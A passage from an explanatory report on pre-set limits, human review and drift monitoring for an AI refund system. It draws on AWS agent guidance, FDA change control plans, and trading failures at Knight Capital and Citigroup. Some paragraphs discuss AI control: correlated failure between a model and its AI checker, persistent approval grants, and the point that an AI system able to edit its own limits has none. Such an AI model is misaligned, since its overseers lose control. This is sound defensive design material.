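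A cumulative cap also depends on what the software counts. An example rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids further transfers once the total over five minutes reaches 3,000, but it counts only transfers within a single session, meaning one continuous run of activity. If the retailer's system opened a new session for each customer, every session would contain at most one refund, and a $150,000 cap written this way would never apply. AWS also warns that a caller who controls the session's identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. A company-wide cap therefore needs one running total that all sessions share and none can reset.

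The software also needs reliable information. In AWS's basic rules, the only information about the request itself is the tool's inputs, which the model usually fills in. If the model invents an order number, a rule that checks only whether the field contains a number will let it through. One of the session rules addresses this by allowing a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier. The retailer's software could likewise fetch the order itself and confirm the price.

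Some organisations may prefer a second AI model as the check, because it can weigh a customer's explanation in ways a fixed rule can't. But the two models may make the same mistakes. In a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of cases where the first system errs and the check misses it ÷ (first system's error rate × check's miss rate on independently planted errors)

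Suppose 2% of the retailer's 3,000 daily refunds are wrong, and the second model misses 10% of the wrong refunds that staff plant to test it. If the models fail independently, six wrong refunds a day get past both and ρ is 1. If the second model instead misses half of the first model's actual mistakes, 30 get through and ρ is 5. Testing the second model only on planted errors would then underestimate the number of wrong refunds that get through by a factor of five.

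Ghanem argues that fixed rules can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, which for the $200 check means only refunds that are too large. The paper's central claim is that AI systems built from shared materials fail together when they write, defend and test software. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles. Still, an organisation can calculate the ratio for its own pair of systems before relying on one to check the other.

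### What should happen at the limit

A hard limit stops the decision automatically, and neither the system nor the operator making the decision can override it. The organisation has to choose what happens to the blocked case. A soft limit gives a warning that the operator may dismiss. It suits amounts that are unusual but often correct, though its protection depends on how well the operator judges the warning.

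| Response | Effect at the retailer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The customer gets no refund | Customers with valid but unusual claims lose their money |
| Hold | The request waits for a clerk | Delay and clerks' time |
| Fall back | A simpler rule decides | Cruder decisions, from a rule that needs its own tests |
| Stop the whole system | Every request waits | Delay for customers whose cases had nothing wrong |

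Holding works well for a single $240 coat but badly for a breach of the daily cap. If the midnight fault stops payments at 1:48 a.m. and clerks must decide all of the day's remaining 9,250 requests, they face about 308 hours of work. To shorten the queue, the retailer might use a fallback rule that automatically refunds returns under $50 once the warehouse has scanned the parcel and leaves the rest for clerks. This rule would have to run separately from the faulty system and have its own cap.

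Cases held for review need a deadline. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing a case to a second reviewer, or applying a safe default, when the first reviewer is unavailable. AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, typically treats blocking the action as the safe choice. That makes sense for deleting a database, but blocking a refund saves the retailer money at the expense of a customer who may have done nothing wrong, so "safe" needs a more careful definition.

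Whether an action can be undone is often the best guide. The retailer can pay a held refund tomorrow but may never recover a wrongful one, which favours holding. A few days' delay to an emergency welfare payment could leave someone without food, so the agency might do better to pay first and investigate afterwards. Ghanem also considers how serious the consequences are, how quickly someone must act, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an opponent may try to manipulate the system. These criteria can conflict, as when an urgent payment is the kind a fraudster may imitate.

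A limit can also attach conditions to an action instead of only allowing or blocking it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues at the company SuperAgentX AI, proposes a check that returns a decision together with a set of obligations, such as human approval or a record for auditors. At the retailer, a $180 refund could go through on condition that the system notifies a supervisor. The retailer could then watch amounts near the limit without delaying customers, although a supervisor who receives too many notices will probably stop reading them.

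### Who may change a limit

An AI system that can edit its own limits effectively has none. Ghanem keeps people in charge of the specification (what the system ought to do), holds them accountable, and lets them halt the system as a last resort. At the retailer, the head of customer service could propose a change to a limit, the finance director could approve it, and an engineer could implement it. The clerks who handle held requests should contribute evidence but shouldn't change the limit alone, because raising it would shorten their own queue.

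Each version of the rules needs a number, a date and the names of the people who approved it. Without that record, nobody can later work out which limit applied to a disputed refund. Before release, engineers should test requests on both sides of every boundary. An AWS guide includes one such test, a $750 refund request that the software should deny. The retailer should also run requests from past days, including the recall day, through the new rules to see how many valid refunds the rules would block.

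Emergencies require a faster way to change limits. On the day of a recall, two managers might raise the cap to $200,000 until midnight. The old cap then returns automatically, because a temporary change with no expiry date can easily become permanent.

Approving one case can also change a limit for later ones. AWS's security guidance describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a type of action once and similar actions go through unreviewed. The rules that let some Claude Code commands run without approval work this way. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command or resource rather than to every future action of a given type. It also recommends keeping grants revocable, and either excluding higher-risk actions or asking people to reconfirm them periodically.

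### How the FDA approves future changes in advance

Requiring full approval for every small change would cause delays like those of per-decision review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. But a manufacturer can describe its intended changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

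The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition, is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The plans are optional. The FDA's separate guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026, according to the insurer Medmarc's note *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

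In a January 2025 webinar on the earlier edition, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it doesn't highlight) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the software, making it 20% faster while performing as well as the original, so it can document the change without a new submission. Using the software with a different dose of the drug would require a new submission because the plan doesn't cover that change.

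Comparing each new version with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a manufacturer updated its software every month and compared each version only with the previous one, it might miss a 0.4-percentage-point drop in accuracy each time. Twelve such drops would reduce accuracy by almost five points in a year. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effect of all the planned changes.

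National regulators set out similar principles in August 2026 in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's (IMDRF) *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Acceptance criteria should be numerical, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the plan should include a way to block changes that fail them. All changes must stay within the device's original purpose. Revising the plan will usually require new authorisation, since a manufacturer could otherwise loosen the criteria whenever a change failed them.

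The retailer could adopt the same structure. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new requests for the same products, but only if the new version makes no more wrongful refusals or payments than the original did on a fixed set of test cases. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use. Extending the system to hotel bookings would need separate approval.

However, a medical manufacturer has to convince a regulator, while the retailer would approve its own plan. IMDRF also acknowledges that the plans make the first review more complex, so some of the work moves to the start. These documents set out a procedure for approving changes, which isn't evidence that devices changed under it remain safe.

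Advance approval is harder when another company controls the model. If the retailer rents its AI model from a supplier, an update by the supplier could alter thousands of refund decisions without any change by the retailer. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. The paper suggests that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own version, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It sets no policy, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

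### Tight limits, loose limits and what nobody can measure

Suppose, as before, that the refund system gets 1% of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong. Say that 60 of the 100 mistakes are refunds it should have refused and 40 are refusals of valid claims. The retailer can send more refunds to clerks by lowering the largest amount the system may pay alone. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off:

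| Largest automatic refund | Refunds clerks check each day | Time at two minutes each | Wrong refunds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 765 | 25.5 hours | 20 of 60 |
| $100 | 255 | 8.5 hours | 7 of 60 |
| $200 | 15 | 30 minutes | 1 of 60 |
| $500 | 0 | None | 0 of 60 |

A $500 limit stops nothing on an ordinary day, though it would still stop a faulty $50,000 payment. A $50 limit gives the clerks more than three full days' work every day, and 40 of the 60 wrong refunds still go out because they are too small to be stopped. The clerks also have to find the other 20 among 745 correct refunds, and people tend to miss errors this rare.

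AWS suggests watching the length of the approval queue and adjusting thresholds when reviewers show signs of fatigue. This is sensible up to a point, but if the retailer raises its limit every time the queue grows, the limit will depend far more on the number of clerks than on the risk of a wrong refund.

The retailer can ease the trade-off between clerks' workload and missed mistakes by choosing a better condition than the refund amount, which is a weak sign of whether a refund is justified. The system could hold requests from customers who report a missing parcel for the third time in a month, or whose parcel was signed for on delivery. These conditions might send fewer cases to clerks and catch more mistakes, and the retailer can test whether they do on past requests before relying on them.

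Many important qualities have no such field in the database. Software can't tell from a $35 refund request marked "defective product" whether the blender arrived broken, or whether the system gave a fair hearing to a customer who explained the problem badly. The retailer could ask an AI model to score each customer's story from 0 to 1 and require at least 0.7 for a refund. But that limit would apply to the model's score rather than to the quality the score is meant to measure. If the model wrongly scores customers who write in a second language below 0.7, the rule will consistently deny them refunds.

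To reduce wrongful refusals like these 40, the retailer could add a different kind of limit, forbidding the system to refuse any request under $50 when the receipt matches an order. The system would then have to either pay or send the case to a clerk. If 1,000 of the 7,000 daily refusals fit that description, clerks would need another 33 hours a day to read them all. Paying them all automatically, at an average of $25, would cost $25,000 a day and bring ordinary daily spending to $145,000, only $5,000 below the cap.

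## What have pre-set limits done in financial trading?

Since 2011, US regulators have required stockbrokers to check orders automatically against pre-set limits before the orders reach an exchange, because much of modern trading is too fast for people to review each decision. In August 2012, for example, faulty software at one broker made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. When the checks fail badly, regulators investigate and publish what each limit stopped and what got through.

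People rarely publish accounts of a limit stopping a mistyped order, so the cases below show how limits fail but not how often they fail.

### What the rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the main US rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order against a broker that broke the rule, sets out its requirements. A broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a cumulative credit or capital threshold set in advance. It must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is outside set limits or because they duplicate earlier orders. The price and size limits must apply either to single orders or to all orders over a short period.

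The rule also requires each broker to describe its controls in writing and review at least once a year whether they work. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Because each broker chooses its own thresholds, the rule is closer to the leash that Coglianese and Crum favour than to a fixed guardrail.

The EU's MiFID II directive requires firms that trade by algorithm to set trading thresholds and prevent erroneous orders. Its technical standards also require a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

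### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called an order router to split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

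In July 2012, Knight installed new software that was supposed to replace Power Peg on eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new software also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started running Power Peg. It sent millions of child orders for 212 small customer orders.

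In the 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The individual trades looked ordinary, averaging about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would have stopped almost nothing. The problem was visible only in their total. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders placed before the market opened, which included all 212 customer orders.

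Knight had a $2 million limit on the total held in an account that collected many of the unwanted trades. But Knight had not connected that limit to the router, so the router kept sending orders after the account had passed it. Knight's final positions added up to more than 3,000 times the limit. If those positions grew at a steady pace, a firm-wide cap connected to the router and set $500 million above Knight's ordinary business would have stopped the orders in under four minutes.

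Without that connection, Knight depended on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened. But their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember the limit to know that Knight had passed it. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

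Knight's staff had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. A hard limit would have stopped the orders before anyone understood the fault.

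The SEC also criticized how Knight had reviewed its controls. The first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it could not reveal that a control was missing. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks sent price quotes based on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

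Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Much of the harm was to other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A cap on Knight's losses would have protected these investors only if it had stopped the orders early enough.

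### Citigroup, May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading firm had many of the automatic checks that Knight lacked. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated what happened there on 2 May 2022. The FCA supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

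According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

This was a person's mistake and not an algorithm's. But automatic limits apply to an order whoever made the mistake, and the FCA's figures show how far this one got:

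| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The automatic checks stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. The trading algorithm also limited the damage. It was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. This slow pace effectively limited the rate of selling, though nobody had intended it as a safety measure. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had meant to.

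The hard limits at order entry applied to each stock separately, blocking any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders just under $2 billion each would be worth almost $700 billion and still pass the $2 billion limit. Citigroup needed a hard limit on the whole basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. New York's $4 billion limit would have cancelled the entire order.

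London had a soft limit of $100 million on the basket, and the order breached it. The trader saw a pop-up window with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One click overrode all the soft warnings, and the trader clicked without reading the whole list. Repetition and overload make reviewers dismiss warnings, and they probably contributed here too. After an incident in 2020, another trader had told Citigroup that the same pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data.

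Reading every warning might not have helped the trader much. The one about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the system could not find the value, because a price feed had failed. The same failure corrupted the figure that the trader used to check the order. With no price available, the software multiplied 58 million units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. If a limit cannot calculate the amount it is supposed to check, it should block the order instead of adding another warning that a trader can dismiss.

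Per-decision review then gave the trader another chance to catch the mistake. A final confirmation window correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK".

Monitoring did no better. The team that normally watched these trades was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why European share prices were falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed a warning at 9:31 and followed up four hours later, but the trader had noticed the error on a risk screen and cancelled the order about 20 minutes before the first e-mail.

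Citigroup lost $48 million. Within two weeks, it had added the $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower single-stock limit would not have been enough on its own, because 349 orders of $250 million each still total $87 billion. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

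### Limits that nobody looked after

One of Citigroup's checks suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the Covid pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years. On the day of the error, the check suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that the 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

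The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders had changed other limits without proper control. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, and 31 of these raised the limit. Citigroup's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders did not know that.

A limit can also stop working by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its technicians to switch off some checks that duplicated others. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that blocks repeated orders, along with checks on price and volume. Four months later, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one stock. By the time staff stopped them, the system had generated 1,066,493 orders, which at that rate takes about half an hour. Citigroup's monitoring teams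 had received no warning because the control that should have produced one was off, and they couldn't distinguish that from a day when there was nothing to block. Regularly sending a test order that the limit ought to block would show whether it was still working.

Reviews had identified several of these weaknesses before the $444 billion order. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits. In the same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulates, stressing the importance of automatic blocks on large trades and asking them to assess themselves against the problems it had found. Citigroup found weaknesses in all 11 areas and drew up 59 remedial actions, which it was still working through when the trader made the mistake. An outside reviewer later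 concluded that the firm had tested its systems one by one but had never tested an order's whole path through them, which would have revealed the gaps between limits.

In one of the regulator's examples, a limit that worked as designed led to a loss. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit, which applied to each order separately even though the two would largely have cancelled out. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no maximum price. They didn't notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

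### When many limits act at once

The same problem can affect a whole market. US exchanges follow a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each stock's recent price. Trades cannot take place outside the band. If the price stays at the edge, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes, which gives people time to work out whether the price makes sense.

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply at the opening after a sell-off in Asia. SEC staff examined that morning in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). They counted 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

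Many of these pauses involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Dealers usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can do this only if they can price and trade both. By 9:35, five minutes after the official start, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Its opening process is partly manual, especially on volatile days. Offers to buy or sell exchange-traded products near the current price were more than 90% below normal, just as a wave of selling arrived. Prices fell through their bands, and the resulting pauses made it even harder for dealers to trade. Trading in 50 funds paused more than four times, and in one fund it paused 11 times,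 according to a memo by SEC (2017) economists.

Some bands were in the wrong place from the start. When a stock had no trade in the opening auction, the plan set the first band around the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Suppose a share closed at $40 on Friday, and on Monday the only offers are to buy at $20 and to sell at $42. The midpoint is $31. With a 10% band, nobody can trade above $34.10, so the limit blocks a sensible trade at $38. The SEC memo cites an analysis by the exchanges, which found that this method often produced a skewed starting price and that most of the halts involved stocks with no opening trade. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) reports that 773 of the pauses came when prices hit the top of the band and 505 when they hit the bottom, on a morning known for its falling prices. The skewed starting prices may help explain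 this, though prices that rebounded after a steep fall would also have hit the top.

Another limit, the market-wide circuit breaker, failed to trigger. It pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and the live value of its holdings fell 8%. But the official index, which the breaker relies on, fell only 5.2%, because its calculation used Friday's closing price for every company whose shares had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Like Citigroup's basket limit, the breaker depended on prices that were missing at the time.

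It is harder to establish how much the pauses themselves added to the disorder. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) describes the SEC staff's research note as factual, with little or no conjecture and no policy recommendations. The claim that pauses made things worse comes mainly from people in the industry. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex, told the committee that dealers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading after a pause, which kept the cycle going. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, argued that the lack of common rules for restarting trading may have contributed to the volatility.

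A study that the SEC commissioned from the consultancy Cornerstone Research suggests otherwise. It looked at options and futures linked to the affected stocks and found that trading conditions deteriorated about as much around these limits as around other large price moves. According to the SEC memo, this implies that either conditions would have worsened without the limits, or traders had pulled back because they expected a limit to take effect. In the second case, the limits would still be partly responsible. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that badly placed bands and uncoordinated restarts caused some unnecessary pauses, but much of the turmoil might have happened anyway.

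Later changes kept the limits but altered how they worked. Since July 2016, the limits for a stock with no opening trade have initially been based on the previous day's closing price, which the SEC expected to prevent pauses unrelated to extraordinary volatility, according to Deloitte. In January 2017, the SEC approved another change that makes other exchanges wait to resume trading in a paused stock until its main exchange has reopened it. One commenter quoted in the Federal Register (2017) expected this to produce more accurate prices and make a second pause less likely.

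Limits can interact in similar ways in other organisations. If the retailer's daily cap blocks valid refunds, customers may submit their requests again, and a rule against repeated requests may then flag those customers as suspected fraudsters. Each limit could pass a test on its own, so the retailer would find the problem only by testing them together.

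## How does monitoring find decisions that have gone wrong?

A wrong decision that stays within every limit looks like any other in the retailer's records. To find such decisions, the retailer can watch the requests that come in, the decisions that go out and what happens afterwards:

| What staff watch | Example for refunds | When they know it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of requests that report a missing parcel | Before the decision | New kinds of request, or a broken data feed |
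| Decisions | The grant rate and the average payment | Within minutes | A change in how the system behaves |
| Outcomes | Whether the returned box contained the item | Days or months later | Whether a decision was wrong |

Only outcomes show directly that a decision was wrong, and they are the last evidence to arrive. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for software that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, also separates outcomes from other evidence, and treats a change in the inputs only as a reason to investigate. Monitoring the inputs cannot prove whether the forecasts have become worse, even if the inputs are steady.

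Both situations can occur at the retailer. A kettle recall changes the inputs sharply even if the system decides every request correctly. Dishonest customers might discover which story the system tends to accept and start telling it. The mix of products and prices would hardly change, but that story would no longer indicate a valid claim as it used to. Researchers call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the link between inputs and correct answers "concept drift".

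Ordinary software monitoring can miss a decline in a model's performance, because standard measures such as processor and memory use can stay normal while it happens (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

### Telling a real change from chance

The grant rate varies from hour to hour even when nothing has changed, and the limits on Shewhart's control chart show how much variation to expect. Suppose the system decides 400 requests an hour and normally grants 30% of them. The standard error, or typical chance variation in the hourly rate, is:

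√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The limits are usually three standard errors above and below the normal rate, which is also the default in the software manual *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*. Here, the limits are about 23% and 37%. The rate would cross one of them by chance alone about once every 370 hours, or 15 days.

If the true grant rate rises to 33%, the observed rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 37% in any given hour, so the chart takes 20 hours on average to signal. By then the retailer has paid 12 extra refunds an hour, or about $9,600 in total.

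A chart of daily rates will almost certainly detect this change within a day. With 10,000 decisions, the standard error is 0.46 points and the upper limit is 31.4%, well below a daily rate of 33%. But the daily chart is worse at detecting short faults. If a fault doubled the grant rate to 60% for one hour, the hourly chart would signal at once, while the rate for the whole day would reach only 31.2%, which is below the limit.

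These limits are valid only if hours differ by chance alone. Customers who write at 3 a.m. may have different complaints from those who write at lunchtime. If the hourly rate varies by 4 points instead of 2.3, limits of 23% and 37% will produce about two false alarms a day. The retailer can avoid this by calculating its limits from the variation it has observed, or by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

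A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts sooner because it adds up evidence from successive hours. An ordinary control chart treats five hours at 34% as five unremarkable readings, but a CUSUM keeps a running total:

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

Here y is the number of standard errors by which this hour's rate exceeds 30%. The chart subtracts the constant k every hour so that chance variation doesn't build up. It signals when C passes a threshold, h. A second total tracks falls in the grant rate in the same way.

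With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a rise to 33% adds about 0.8 to the total in an average hour. The chart signals after about seven hours, by which time the additional refunds have cost about $3,400. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two kinds of chart using the same settings. The figures show the average number of readings before each one signals:

| Size of the shift | Control chart | CUSUM |
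|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard errors | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard error | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard errors | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard errors | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is slightly slower to detect large shifts, so organisations often run both charts together. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift that staff most want to detect. With that setting, the CUSUM detects such a shift sooner on average than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

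After an alarm, staff can also use the running total to estimate the size of the shift and when it began. If C reaches 5.4 after seven hours above zero, the estimated shift is 0.5 + 5.4 ÷ 7, or about 1.3 standard errors, which puts the new grant rate at about 33%. The seven hours above zero suggest that the change began about seven hours earlier. After a repair, staff can restart the total at 2.5 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

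### Measuring change in the requests

A chart of one rate will not show that the mix of requests has changed. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. It compares the share of cases in each group now with the share in a baseline period:

PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − baseline share) × ln(share now ÷ baseline share)

Suppose the retailer groups its requests by the reason customers give:

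| Reason | Baseline | This week | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Item damaged | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Parcel missing | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The retailer would therefore do nothing, even though 1,000 more customers a day are reporting missing parcels, a claim that is easy to invent.

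The same review describes criticism that the fixed cut-offs ignore the number of cases and groups. With ten equal groups, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time for 100 requests, but almost never for 10,000. Results near a cut-off are also unreliable. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) changed one characteristic of simulated borrowers enough to give an average PSI above 0.25, but the PSI still fell below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets.

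Standard significance tests take the number of cases into account, but with enough data they detect differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test found highly significant drift, but none of it mattered in practice.

The PSI describes many requests together. To find single requests unlike those the system has handled before, the retailer's software can measure how far each one is from its nearest neighbours:

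1. Turn every past request into a set of numbers, such as the price, the days since purchase and the customer's earlier refunds, and put them on a common scale.
2. For a new request, find the ten most similar past requests and calculate the average distance to them.
3. Flag the request if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of past requests.

A $190 refund may be ordinary, and so may a request made 300 days after purchase, but a request that combines the two may have no close neighbours. The method flags about 1% of requests, or 100 a day, even when nothing has changed. Its results also depend on which facts the database records. The request about the $35 blender that arrived broken looks entirely familiar, and a fraudster can copy an ordinary request. An unfamiliar request may also be easy to decide, such as the first refund request for a new product.

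All these methods can fail at the same time when the inputs stay stable but the correct answers change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated gradual changes in mental-health data with 22 inputs. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

### Why most alerts can be false

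A detector that examines individual decisions has a different problem. Wrong decisions may be so rare that most of its alerts are false. Suppose the retailer improves its system so that only 0.5% of its 10,000 daily decisions are wrong. It then buys a detector that catches 90% of wrong decisions and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. The detector flags 45 of the 50 wrong decisions, but also 199 of the 9,950 correct ones. Only 45 of the 244 alerts, or 18%, are real.

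The share of real alerts depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Wrong decisions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

When an AI system makes fewer errors, a larger share of the same detector's alerts are false. If the system gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45% for half of its alerts to be real.

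A detector can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. A clerk can read all 244 alerts in about eight hours, while reading all 10,000 decisions would take 333 hours. People tend to miss mistakes when they are rare, but the clerk finds one in about every five alerts, compared with one in every 200 decisions.

The base rate of fraud varies widely in practice. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses a set of online payments, 3.7% of them fraudulent, and a set of European card payments, 0.15% of them fraudulent. The retailer's detector would be right in about 63% of its alerts on the first set and 6% on the second. Those two percentages were calculated, not measured by fraud analysts.

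Deng's tests also measured how often a model blocks legitimate transactions. The model could block transactions automatically only if audits supported the conclusion that no more than 5% of the blocked transactions were legitimate. For the online and card payments, the audits never supported any blocking, perhaps because there were too few audits and too many false alarms. In a set of Bitcoin transactions used in money-laundering research, the model blocked some, and only about 0.5% of those were legitimate. But 6.3% of the Bitcoin transactions were illicit, and Deng left out those whose status was unknown, so a bank shouldn't expect the same accuracy from its own alerts.

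False alarms also increase with the number of things an organisation monitors. If the retailer tests 50 figures a day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can expect two or three false alarms a day. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the retailer's tests would be allowed a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day periods of monitoring and found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect. It also found that the PSI produced frequent false alarms when there were fewer than about 200 cases.

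### Missing outcomes, late outcomes and moving baselines

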